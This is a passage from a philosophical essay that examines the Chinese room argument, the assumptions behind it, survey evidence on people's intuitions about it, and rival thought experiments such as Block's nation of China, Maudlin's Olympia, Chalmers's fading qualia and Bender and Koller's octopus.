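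Seth adds an argument from computer science. Software can outlive any particular machine only because hardware constantly corrects errors, which takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so he thinks that if they compute at all, their computations are probably "mortal", meaning they can't be separated from the tissue that performs them. Something similar has happened by accident in electronics. When the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure chips, some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures.

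Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that consciousness should vanish along the way. Seth cites Ned Block's 2019 objection that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, the replacement would affect it, possibly without the person noticing. Seth also doubts that exact replacements are possible, for the reasons just given. He says his arguments make the computational view less plausible but don't disprove it.

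Critics have mostly asked which property of living things is supposed to matter. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, lists Searle, Block, Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith among the biological naturalists, and says it isn't always clear what animals have that computers lack, or why it matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general view but thinks he is probably wrong to rely so heavily on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its sensory input.

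Seth's evidence suggests that copying a brain in silicon would be very hard. But strong AI is only the claim that some program is sufficient for a mind, and that program might work quite differently from a brain. Defenders of biology can point out that everything known to be conscious is alive. This is evidence, but it is hard to interpret, because all the known cases also have nervous systems and an evolutionary history, and nobody has been able to vary these features separately.

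The same uncertainty affects Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answered that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. Both examples are correct. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, so neither can settle the question by choosing an example.

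This assumption is the most likely to gain support that doesn't depend on rejecting strong AI first, because biologists could find out which features of brains matter for consciousness. But Seth's argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. To reach Searle's verdict about understanding Chinese, someone would have to add that understanding requires consciousness. The evidence would also come from studying neurons and metabolism rather than from imagining the man in the room.

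### Does computation exist only for an observer?

In 1980, Searle took it for granted that computers run programs. By the 1990s, he thought he had conceded too much. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* argued that nothing is a computer in itself. Physics describes voltages and molecules, and people decide to treat some of them as symbols. He said that someone with enough ingenuity could find a pattern of moving molecules in a wall that matched the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. In The New York Review of Books, he presented this as extending the Chinese room argument from the claim that meaning isn't intrinsic to syntax to the claim that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics.

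Chalmers and Block replied that a wall doesn't do what a computer does. A program specifies what would happen in every case, including cases that never arise. If δ is the program's table of transitions, a machine runs the program only if

for every state s and every input i, if the machine were in s and received i, it would move to δ(s, i).

A program with ten states and ten possible inputs has 100 rules, each giving the next state for one combination of state and input. If one run takes three steps, an observer can watch a wall for a moment, pick out four successive arrangements of its molecules, and label them with the run's four states. The labels fit the three steps that occurred, but nothing about the wall makes it true that a different input would have led to a different state. The wall therefore fails to satisfy the other 97 rules, which a working computer does satisfy.

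This is a convincing answer to the claim that a wall runs WordStar. Preston argues that it misses Searle's deeper point that syntax depends on observers, however strictly anyone defines computation. Even in a real computer, people decide that a certain voltage counts as a 1. Erden, in *Models, maps and metaphors*, defends Searle with Kant's idea that applying any concept to an object requires an observer. But that would also apply to "neuron" and "digestion", so it gives no special reason to doubt that computation is real.

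The labels we give to physical states may matter little, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If a light square of bread stands for 0 and a dark one for 1, a toaster is a device that rewrites 0s as 1s, but the bread turns brown whether or not anyone uses those labels. Likewise, the pattern of causes among a computer's states exists whatever anyone calls them. Searle would still deny that such a pattern is sufficient for a mind, but not on the grounds that it exists only for observers.

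The claim about observers can be argued for without first rejecting strong AI, but it doesn't support the verdict on the room. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) separates it from Searle's earlier argument, in which he accepted that a machine has symbols but denied that they determine a meaning. If there is no fact about what program anything runs, strong AI is unclear rather than false, and there is no fact about whether the operator runs a program. The premise that he could run the right program without understanding Chinese is then as unclear as the view it was meant to refute. If there is such a fact, Searle loses his best answer to the objection that his stomach, unlike the room, doesn't run a program for Chinese.

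The table gives the verdict that follows with and without each assumption.

| Assumption | Verdict if it is true | Verdict if it is false | Can anyone support it without first rejecting strong AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always know whether they understand | The operator doesn't understand Chinese, but something else might | The operator probably doesn't, judging by his behaviour | Only in part, since reports are usually but not always reliable |
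| Behaviour is no evidence of understanding once a program explains it | The room's good answers count for nothing | The answers are some evidence that something understands | No |
| Understanding requires consciousness | Nothing understands if the program produces no consciousness | The room might understand and feel nothing | Yes, from work on perception and thought, though it is disputed |
| Meaning depends only on what is inside a system | A camera and limbs make no difference, and the verdict depends on which inner feature matters | The sealed room may not understand, but a robot with the same program might | Yes, but some theories of this kind favour strong AI |
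| Machines have only derived intentionality | Nothing in the room understands | The system's states might be about hamburgers | No, although there are good reasons to think that something has underived intentionality |
| Understanding needs causal powers that brains have and programs lack | The program produces no understanding | The verdict stays open | Possibly, from biology, but the current evidence is about consciousness |
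| Computation exists only relative to an observer | Strong AI has no clear meaning, and neither does the claim that the operator runs the program | The room runs a definite program, and the verdict stays open | Yes, but it doesn't support the verdict |

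## Asking where the intuition comes from

Searle's opponents can reject most of the assumptions he needs without giving up anything they believe. His argument therefore depends heavily on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the fifth question on the checklist is whether to trust that intuition. Brendel traces shared intuitions to a common biology or culture, so it helps to know how many people share this one and what in the story produces it.

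### How many people agree with Searle

PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the list of a hundred items for a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, includes "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post on the results, 67 per cent chose or leaned towards "doesn't understand" and 18 per cent "understands".

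PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 1,785 respondents, about 23 per cent of the philosophers invited. Only a random sixth of them were assigned the question about the Chinese room. Volunteers raised the number of people shown a typical question of this kind to about 1,100. Some of those people skipped it or said they didn't know the topic well enough, so the percentages probably come from fewer than 1,100 people, many of them volunteers.

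The question also leaves unclear whether "Chinese room" means the operator or the whole system, so a philosopher thinking of the operator could answer "doesn't understand" and still accept the systems reply. According to the same blog post, 33 per cent of respondents were functionalists about consciousness, nearly twice the share who thought the room understands. Unless most of the functionalists skipped the question about the room, many of them must have their own reasons for siding with Searle, such as thinking that the room runs the wrong kind of program or has too little contact with the world.

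People who have never studied philosophy are much less sure. In *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) gave 127 Americans with no philosophy courses a version of Searle's story in which the operator, Jenny, looks up each note in a manual and copies out the reply listed there. Participants rated their agreement that the "computational system consisting of Jenny and her instruction manual" understood the notes, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) through 4 (in between) to 7 (completely agree).

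Men agreed more than women. Buckwalter and Stich were looking for differences like this because they suspected that some women leave philosophy when their intuitions clash with their teachers'. But the difference did not replicate in two other papers. Adleberg, Thompson and Nahmias (2014), in *Do men and women have different philosophical intuitions?*, gave the story to 158 students at Georgia State University. Seyedsayamdost (2013), in *On Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, gave it to 103 people on Mechanical Turk, the online platform Buckwalter and Stich had used, and to 80 more through SurveyMonkey.

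| Sample | Men's average (number) | Women's average (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, Mechanical Turk | 4.13 (54) | 3.25 (73) |
| Georgia State students | 3.54 (71) | 3.98 (87) |
| Repeat on Mechanical Turk | 3.31 (48) | 3.31 (55) |
| SurveyMonkey | 3.66 (35) | 3.82 (45) |
| All four, weighted by size | 3.66 (208) | 3.61 (260) |

Adleberg and colleagues suspected that the original difference came from running many tests, since about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance. Buckwalter and Stich recruited 1,836 people, but the four cases they report account for only 384 of them. They excluded people who had studied philosophy, but don't report how many. The student sample is weak evidence because it could reliably detect only a difference that explained at least 9 per cent of the variation in answers, and the original difference explained about 3 per cent. However,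 the women in that sample agreed more than the men, which is the opposite of the original result.

Philosophers still disagree about whether philosophical intuitions generally differ between groups, as Joshua Knobe and his critics Edouard Machery and Stich do in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*. For the Chinese room, the disagreement within each group is a bigger problem for Searle. The average over all 468 people is 3.63, only slightly on his side of the midpoint. In six of the eight groups, the standard deviation was higher than 2, the value it would have had if people had spread evenly over the seven options. So some people firmly agreed that the system understood Chinese and others firmly disagreed, rather than everyone hesitating near the middle.

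Jenny's manual should have made people more likely to agree with Searle, because it is a list of prepared answers, the kind of program that Block compared to a toaster. But the story also calls Jenny and her manual "an unusual sort of computer", which may have nudged people towards the systems reply.

### What a description of the parts does

Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, blames the intuition on the way philosophers tell such stories. Adleberg argues that people are unlikely to see something as an agent when they can see how its parts produce its behaviour, and that they rarely think something is conscious unless they see it as an agent.

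The link between agency and consciousness comes from a model by Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols. On this model, simple cues such as eyes, or movement with no obvious physical cause, lead people to treat a thing as an agent. Treating it as an agent inclines them to think it conscious, and otherwise they have no such inclination. To test the model, the researchers gave people two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of a thing with a property. People attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70 per cent of trials, but to plants in 10 per cent and to vehicles in 6 per cent. They also took longer to deny these feelings to insects than to vehicles, as if they were resisting an inclination.

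Adleberg relies on earlier experiments for the claim that mechanical explanations make it harder to see something as an agent. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as characters with aims. Shapes that move in a straight line at a constant speed don't usually have this effect, presumably because a push would explain their motion. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran found that people attributed less free will and responsibility to characters when a story explained their behaviour by neuroscience instead of by thoughts and plans.

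Jack and colleagues scanned people's brains while they solved problems about other people's beliefs or about mechanics, such as where a flare fired from a moving snowmobile would land. Thinking about beliefs activated one network of brain regions and suppressed another, while thinking about mechanics did the reverse. Adleberg compares this to a microphone and an infrared detector that share one power supply. While the microphone is on, the lack of an infrared reading doesn't show that there is no infrared light. Likewise, readers who are thinking about the room as machinery may fail to detect a mind even if it has one.

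None of these experiments was about the Chinese room. Nahmias and his colleagues asked about responsibility, not consciousness, and insects differ from vehicles in being alive as well as in looking like agents. Adleberg also has to assume that readers deny the room understands because they deny it is conscious, and presents this only as plausible. Robots are another difficulty. People in a study by Gray, Gray and Wegner rated them as having moderate agency but very little experience. Adleberg answers that people know robots are machines and override their first impression. But if people can always override that impression, it is hard to say what result would count against the model.

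Adleberg proposed a direct test in which everyone would read Searle's description. Some would see pictures of the person inside consulting the instructions, while others would see the room from outside as it communicated with Chinese speakers. The thesis doesn't report any results from such a test. The closest evidence comes from the studies of Jenny, which count against the strong version of the theory, that mechanical descriptions almost always stop people from seeing a mind. Jenny's story is thoroughly mechanical, so if that version were true, the scores should have been close to 1. There might still be a milder effect, but measuring it would require a version of the story without the mechanism.

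David Barnett's rival explanation is that people can't think of anything composed of other things as conscious. A pair of people, for example, doesn't seem to have a mind of its own, however the two are related. Adleberg prefers the agency account because viewers in another experiment attributed intentions to groups of shapes that moved together. It makes little difference to Searle which of them is right, because he thinks brains produce minds, and brains are composed of other things too.

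Even if mechanical descriptions have this effect, Adleberg needs the further premise that they are irrelevant to whether a thing is conscious. Describing a woman's neurons doesn't make her unconscious. But a description can give people relevant information. Someone who learns that a stage mind reader wears an earpiece is right to stop believing in his powers, and Searle thinks that learning about the program should change people's minds in the same way.

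Adleberg has a better argument, which starts from human beings, as the answer to Leibniz's mill does. People also seem mindless when they are described as collections of cells. Since we can check that case and the intuition is misleading there, we have good reason to distrust it where we can't check.

### The view from outside

People who use chatbots are like the people outside Searle's room, who see the answers but not the rulebook. Marginal Revolution's *The Chinese Room Thinks* (2022) reacts from that position to the output of a Google language model. It says the computer was obviously reasoning and concludes that the Chinese room understands. It answers doubts about the mechanism with the systems reply.

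One blogger can't show how common this reaction is. Even if most chatbot users shared it, the contrast with Jenny would be hard to interpret. A chatbot answers in seconds, and Pinker thought slowness helped to hide understanding. It also answers in the user's own language, runs a very different program from Jenny's list, and has no clerk inside who says he understands nothing. To isolate the effect of seeing the mechanism, a researcher would have to give two groups the same conversation and show only one how the program produced it.

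The contrast also wouldn't show that the users were right. People who see only behaviour can attribute minds to things that have none, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did when they saw motives in triangles. If seeing the machinery can also lead people to overlook a real mind, then neither group's impression is reliable.

### How much weight an intuition deserves

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2014 that thought experiments are useful for suggesting hypotheses and exposing flaws in theories, but harmful when people treat the resulting intuitions as evidence for a hypothesis. In his view, evidence should be reliable, repeatable, robust, shared between observers and causally connected with the world. He thinks intuitions are brain processes that are poorly suited to meeting these conditions.

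An intuition isn't unreliable just because it is a brain process, since seeing is a brain process too. But Searle's verdict does poorly on Thagard's conditions. People who read the same story about Jenny disagreed, and the verdict is less convincing when the rulebook changes. The causal connection is also weak, because Searle's readers had never met anything like a room that could hold a conversation. Gettier's readers had never met Smith, but they could draw on their experience of people who were right by luck.

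Searle could reply that he is doing what Thagard allows, because he offers the room as a counterexample to a theory. But he is still using the reader's intuition as evidence. Galileo exposed a flaw in Aristotle's theory by deriving a contradiction from it, whereas strong AI's implication that something in the room understands Chinese contradicts only the reader's intuition.

Mizrahi, in *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, compares intuition pumps to optical illusions, which make people judge by sight in conditions where sight is unreliable. The comparison suits thought experiments whose details push readers towards one answer. But people can measure the two lines in an illusion to confirm that they are equal, and they have no similar way to check their intuitions about understanding.

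Block made a more limited point in his own 1980 commentary on Searle. Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain things don't think, and Block held that such intuitions can be overruled. Adleberg cites a precedent from physics. Henri Poincaré argued that people's sense of space evolved because it was useful, not because it was accurate, so they should trust the best available theory when it conflicts with that sense. A similarly successful theory of understanding could justify overruling Searle's verdict, but psychologists don't have one yet. Block's point therefore makes the verdict easier to reject but doesn't show that it is wrong.

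The intuition may also contain less to overrule than Searle supposed. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen, in *Interpreting Intuitions*, argue that many intuitions are vague feelings, which people interpret using what they already believe. The Chinese room gives readers a sense that something is missing, but they can't tell from the feeling whether it is missing from the room or from their own understanding of what happens there. If this is right, Searle and his critics could have the same intuition and disagree only about how to interpret it.

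### Trained judgment and first-person reflection

Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers are experts at thought experiments, much as scientists are at laboratory experiments. If so, the philosophers' 67 per cent should count for more than the scattered answers about Jenny. But it is unclear how philosophers would have acquired this expertise. Chess players can learn from the games they lose after misjudging a position, but no philosopher has ever been able to check a verdict on the room.

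Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, cite research in which the order in which cases were presented affected professional philosophers' moral judgments, sometimes when it didn't affect other people's. Most of the studies they discuss are about morality or knowledge, not minds, and they admit it is still unclear how well the results will replicate. Still, the research gives little support to the idea that philosophical training protects people from irrelevant influences.

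Searle's defenders can also say that explaining an intuition doesn't refute it. Scientists can explain how the eyes and brain let someone see a table without giving anyone a reason to doubt that the table is there. Likewise, Adleberg could be right about the psychology even if the room understands nothing. But Adleberg concludes only that the intuition isn't good evidence, which follows if people would have it whether or not anything in the room understood. The table is different because people usually wouldn't see one if it weren't there.

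Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, denies that surveys can replace first-person reflection. In a philosophical thought experiment, he says, you use only your competence with a concept to judge whether it applies to an imagined case. The question is what is true in the case, not what people would say about it. A survey participant might answer from general beliefs about computers instead, so someone still has to think the case through to interpret the results.

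Ludwig allows four answers to a yes-or-no question about a case: yes, no, that the scenario doesn't give enough information, and that the question presupposes something false. People who read about Jenny could only choose a number from 1 to 7. Anyone who wondered what else might be in her manual could reasonably have wanted to say the story didn't give enough information.

Ludwig's defence helps Searle with the operator, since Searle doesn't need a survey to know that matching shapes wouldn't teach him Chinese. It helps him less with the rest of the room, where he has to apply the concept of understanding to something other than himself, and competent speakers disagree about the answer. Ludwig also exempts natural kind concepts, which he thinks are "peculiarly unsuited" to this method because people can use a word like "gold" competently without knowing what makes something gold. If understanding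 is similar, scientists will have to discover what it is, and we can't work out by reflecting on the Chinese room whether anything in it understands.

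## The same checklist applied to other thought experiments

If reflecting on the Chinese room can't settle whether anything in it understands Chinese, a different thought experiment might do better. Philosophers have imagined mills, nations, machines made of buckets and brains made of chips, some to show that machines can't have minds and others to show that they can. The same five questions apply to each. It also helps to separate thought experiments about consciousness from those about understanding, because a machine might have one without the other.

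### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of his *Monadology*, Leibniz imagines walking through an enlarged thinking machine. He argues that a visitor would find nothing among the parts to explain a perception, so perception must belong to a simple substance, meaning something without parts.

An enlarged brain would be no more revealing, but Leibniz would have accepted that, since he thought no arrangement of matter could explain perception. An enlarged calculator is a better test of his story. The visitor would see parts acting on one another and nothing that looked like addition, yet someone who knew which states stood for which numbers could explain why the answers were right. Leibniz doesn't say what his visitor knows about the machine, and he assumes that anyone who saw the parts would recognise an explanation of perception if there were one.

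Leibniz's defenders can reply that the code explains only what the calculator prints, whereas a perception also feels like something. This is a real puzzle, but Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, separates it from the question of which physical systems have minds. Scientists might discover the conditions under which a system is conscious and still not understand how a physical process gives rise to experience. The mill illustrates this difficulty, which Leibniz treats as proof that no machine can perceive.

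### The nation of China

Block's 1978 story is also about experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, every citizen of China gets a list of telephone numbers. At a set time, some of them ring everyone on their lists, the people who answer ring everyone on theirs, and so on. Nobody has to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it matches the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain. If pain is whatever plays a certain causal role, the nation is in pain, even if no citizen feels any. (Lawrence Davis had told a similar story in a 1974 talk, about a giant robot run by offices full of people with telephones.)

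Block cautiously concluded that the intuition casts "prima facie doubt" on functionalism (quoted in Adleberg). He thought people could tentatively reject the theory if they had no reason to disregard the intuition and no good argument on the other side.

The nation is better specified than the Chinese room in one way, because its pattern of calls comes from a working brain. A functionalist therefore can't complain that Block chose the wrong program. Pain also makes a creature wince, which the nation can't do in the version with telephones because it has no body. In Block's original, the citizens control an artificial body by radio. The same paper describes a robot with billions of tiny people in its head doing the work of a brain.

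Summaries also differ on how much each citizen does. In Adleberg's, a citizen stands for one square in a table of instructions, while in the encyclopedia's, a citizen stands for a neuron. About 1.4 billion people would have to stand in for about 10¹¹ neurons, so each person would do the work of about 70. The level of detail matters to some functionalists. Andy Clark, following the philosopher William Lycan, accepted that a system with large working units might feel nothing. He denied that this refuted functionalism, because the organisation that produces experience might be much finer-grained.

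The most telling variation replaces the citizens in Block's story with neurons. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers says it seems just as strange that 10¹¹ neurons should produce experience, yet they do. Block's story therefore relies on treating strangeness as evidence, which Maudlin also rejects. He calls such stories "the ploy of funny instantiation", and although he shares the intuition that beer cans can't be conscious, he can think of no reason to give it weight. He finds it no harder to see how water in pipes could produce a toothache than how neurons could.

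Chalmers adds that the story might still count against functionalists who say that pain *is* a causal role, if people can coherently imagine the nation feeling nothing. But being able to imagine this leaves open whether, under the actual laws of nature, the right organisation always comes with experience.

### Olympia

Maudlin himself argued against computational theories of consciousness without asking anyone to judge whether a strange machine feels pain. He claimed that three principles can't all be true:

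1. Sufficiency. For any conscious state, there is a program and a tape such that any machine running that program on that tape is in that state while it runs.
2. Necessity. A system is conscious only if it is performing a computation that isn't trivial.
3. Supervenience. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during that period.

Suppose a machine called Klara runs the program for a toothache on a certain tape. Maudlin's other machine, Olympia, uses buckets of water to go through the same sequence of states. Its builder has arranged the parts to produce only that sequence, so it couldn't respond correctly to any other tape. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains that a computationalist will say this is too trivial to count as a computation. Olympia therefore has no toothache under the second principle.

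Maudlin next places a complete Klara beside each step of Olympia, ready to take over if the tape differs from the original. The combined machine can respond correctly to any tape, so by the first principle it has a toothache when it runs on the original one. But on that tape the spare Klaras do nothing. The physical activity is the same with or without them, so by the third principle they can't determine whether the machine has a toothache.

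If a wedge jams each spare machine, the combined machine can no longer handle other tapes. A computationalist would then have to say that the toothache has stopped, although everything that was moving still moves in the same way.

This argument is much better specified than Searle's, because Maudlin states exactly what it takes to run a program. Its weakest point is the third principle. Maudlin defends it by arguing that an inert object with no causal connection to a system couldn't affect what the system feels. But the spare Klaras need some connection to Olympia, or they couldn't take over. This objection isn't decisive, because nothing passes through that connection during the run. Still, a computationalist can insist that what a machine is doing depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances.

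Chalmers and Block relied on such facts when they denied that a wall runs WordStar. Klein's *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* connects Maudlin's argument with this kind of dispute over what counts as running a program. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations*, a direct reply to Maudlin, says that Maudlin misunderstood the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible.

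Olympia would be much less effective against a computational theory of understanding. A toothache can be complete in the moment someone feels it, but whether someone understands Chinese depends on how they would deal with questions nobody has asked yet, so it isn't odd for unused machinery to matter. A machine that could answer only one fixed series of questions wouldn't understand Chinese, and adding the ability to answer others would be relevant even if nobody asked them.

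### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers thought that stories like Block's end in a stand-off, with each side citing its own intuitions. He used a story about replacing neurons to break it. Suppose a silicon copy of his brain, which he calls Robot, has the same organisation but no experience. There could then be a series of brains between his brain and Robot, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips, and all producing the same behaviour. Experience would have to disappear somewhere in the series.

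If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers says this would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. If experience faded instead, someone partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe would praise the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing a tepid pink, and would complain of a throbbing headache while feeling a slight twinge. He would be rational and conscious but wrong about nearly all his experiences. Chalmers finds it more plausible that experience wouldn't fade and that Robot is conscious.

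Searle had described the middle of the series differently. In his version, as chips replace your neurons, you realise you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that this horrified thought has nowhere to occur. Your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the thought.

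People can be badly mistaken about their own experience. Some people with brain damage, for example, deny that they are blind. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. A sceptic can reply that Robot also says it sees bright red, so anyone who discounts Robot's words needs a reason to trust Joe's, which come from the same kind of processing. Chalmers could point out that Joe is conscious and Robot, on the sceptic's view, is not, but he still has to assume that a conscious, rational being would notice such a large change in its experience.

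He defends this assumption with a second story. Suppose chips with the same organisation could make someone see blue instead of red. Somewhere in the series, replacing no more than a tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference to the experience. Surgeons install the chips for that part in Chalmers's head beside the original neurons and add a switch between the two. As they flip the switch, his experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue and back, yet he never notices. Chalmers adds that if this were possible, our experiences might already be changing all the time, since the molecules in our brains are.

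That is a good reason to accept the assumption, but performing the experiment wouldn't give us another reason. Chalmers says he would report seeing the same red throughout and become more convinced of his view. But his functional organisation guarantees that report whether or not his experience changes. The operator's report in Searle's room has the same problem, since he would deny understanding Chinese whether or not there was a virtual mind that did.

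Chalmers specifies that if brain cells other than neurons matter, the surgeons replace those too. If silicon can't perform the cells' functions, no silicon copy is possible, which doesn't refute his principle. These conditions protect the principle but limit what it implies about machines. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only systems made of materials like neurons to be conscious. It also applies to duplicates of a conscious brain, not to every program that behaves intelligently.

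In one variation, Chalmers replaces neurons with tiny people instead of chips. The people gradually take over one another's jobs, leaving written records, until one person does everything with marks on paper. Chalmers concludes that this system would have experiences, although the worker wouldn't share them. The result is a version of the Chinese room that runs a copy of a brain. But one worker couldn't keep up with a brain, so Joe would cheer for a basket long after the game was over unless the argument assumes an impossibly fast worker or a very slow game.

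In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used chip replacement to make a point about meaning. If chips gradually replaced your brain cells, he wrote, you would probably keep talking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He was mocking Searle's view, but Searle could accept the consequence. Pylyshyn's version mostly sets one intuition against another, because it has no argument like Chalmers's about what happens when only some of the cells have been replaced.

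Cole and Foelber also discussed gradual replacement in 1984. In a variation in the encyclopedia, a patient named Otto receives artificial neurons that Searle operates by radio from the Chinese room. Neither man knows about the arrangement. Otto keeps talking about hamburgers, while Searle knows only that he has to work some switches when lights come on. It seems hard to say when Otto would stop understanding English. But Otto has eaten hamburgers and can still see them, so someone who thinks meaning depends on connections with the world can say that Otto understands and the sealed room doesn't.

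### Cole's conscious neurons

Cole imagines that his neurons are conscious and can't believe that together they produce someone who understands English. Although the story involves no machine, it goes further towards answering Searle. It leaves out how a cell could be conscious and what it would think about, but these gaps are harmless. The neurons do the same work as ordinary ones, so Cole would understand English whatever they think.

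The story's main assumption is that being conscious wouldn't change what the neurons do. Given this, readers don't need an intuition about a strange system, because they already know that people with working brains can understand English. The story is a clear counterexample to the inference from "the workers don't understand" to "nothing understands". Searle can still answer, as he did about Haugeland's demon, that neurons have the right causal powers and paper doesn't.

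Maudlin makes a similar point about sensation. Suppose a man in a room runs a program for producing a toothache by working with cards. Nobody would expect his tooth to hurt, even if they believed the program produced pain. If the program did produce pain, the pain would belong to a separate consciousness that depended on his work. The fact that he feels no toothache is therefore no evidence against the theory that running a program can produce pain.

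### An octopus on the telegraph

In a more recent thought experiment about learning a language, Bender and Koller (2020, *Climbing towards NLU*) imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

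The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to reply that way to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what any of A's words refer to, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

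They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Communicative intentions are about something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives expressions and nothing that pairs them with intentions.
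3. So the system can't learn the relation between the two.
4. So it will fail a sufficiently sensitive test of understanding.

Searle assumes that his room answers perfectly but denies that it understands. Bender and Koller predict that the answers in their thought experiment will go wrong, which makes it easier to test. They typed the bear message into GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models are a much harder test of the prediction.

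The story leaves out what A and B have talked about. The octopus would have a much better chance if they had spent years discussing bears, sticks and how to tie knots. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say. But they also say that inventing a weapon takes reasoning and creative thinking, so the octopus might fail for some reason other than not knowing what the words mean. The choice of animal also matters, because an octopus has handled objects and escaped from predators, which gives it something to connect with A's words. A program trained only on text has no such experience, though it might have read far more than one cable could carry.

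The verdict is less obvious if A and B play chess by telegraph. The octopus could learn the rules from the moves and might start beating A. Bender and Koller allow communicative intentions to be about abstract things such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so presumably these intentions can also be about chess. If so, the messages may include what the octopus needs to know.

In a similar example, Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub wouldn't learn how to run one, because it never sees a program's inputs and outputs. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some of the meaning from these tests if its designers had given it the ability to recognise them. They called this partial grounding. But the tests are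 also text, so the concession weakens the claim that text can't contain the missing information. English text likewise contains reports of what happened when people followed instructions.

"Climbing towards NLU" has one main hidden assumption, that a learner can't work out from patterns in text how words relate to what speakers use them to communicate. The paper supports this with research on children. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a screen. But television also shows pictures, so these results are better evidence that children need interaction than that words alone are insufficient. They also don't show that a machine must learn as children do.

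Bender and Koller also leave themselves a way to avoid refutation. They admit that accurate translation by a system trained on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them, but add that its success might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. If they could say this about every task, their argument would no longer make a prediction and would rest on the definition of meaning, just as Searle's rests on his verdict.

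Bender and Koller cite the Chinese room with approval, but their explanation of what is missing differs from Searle's. They think photographs or interaction could help a machine learn meanings, while Searle thought a camera would only give the operator more symbols. Someone could accept their argument and still expect a suitably trained robot to understand English.

### Equal and opposite stories

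The table compares how well each story is specified with how well Searle's is, and lists what would be left of each argument if readers set aside their intuition about the strange case.

| Thought experiment | Subject | Specification compared with the Chinese room | What is left without the intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's mill | Mainly consciousness | Worse, since the parts could be doing anything | A puzzle about how to explain experience |
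| Nation of China | Consciousness | Better, because the pattern comes from a brain | A surprising consequence of functionalism |
| Olympia | Consciousness | Much better | Three principles that can't all be true |
| Fading qualia | Consciousness | Better, if chips can copy neurons | A choice between conscious chips, sudden loss and massive error |
| Pylyshyn's chips | Meaning | Better, on the same condition | Very little |
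| Conscious neurons | Understanding | Incomplete, but harmlessly so | A counterexample to reasoning from the worker to the whole |
| The octopus | Understanding | Clearer about the tasks, vague about the messages | A prediction about which tasks will go wrong |

These differences would do little to reassure Thagard, who proposed in 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. Some of these thought experiments do come in such pairs. Block's nation and Chalmers's crowd of tiny people are organised in much the same way, but Block expects readers to judge that his system has no experience, while Chalmers expects them to judge that his does. The Chinese room has an opposite in a comic science fiction story, cited by Pinker, in which aliens learn that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that humans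 think.

But opposite stories needn't be equally good. Norton also discusses pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. He thinks they show that thought experiments can be wrong, but that people can still use them reliably if they check the reasoning. Chalmers, for example, gives a reason for his conclusion about the crowd, and a reader of Block can examine that reason and reject it. Some stories that seem opposed don't conflict. Cole could be right that a worker's ignorance proves nothing about the whole, and Searle could still be right that no program produces understanding.

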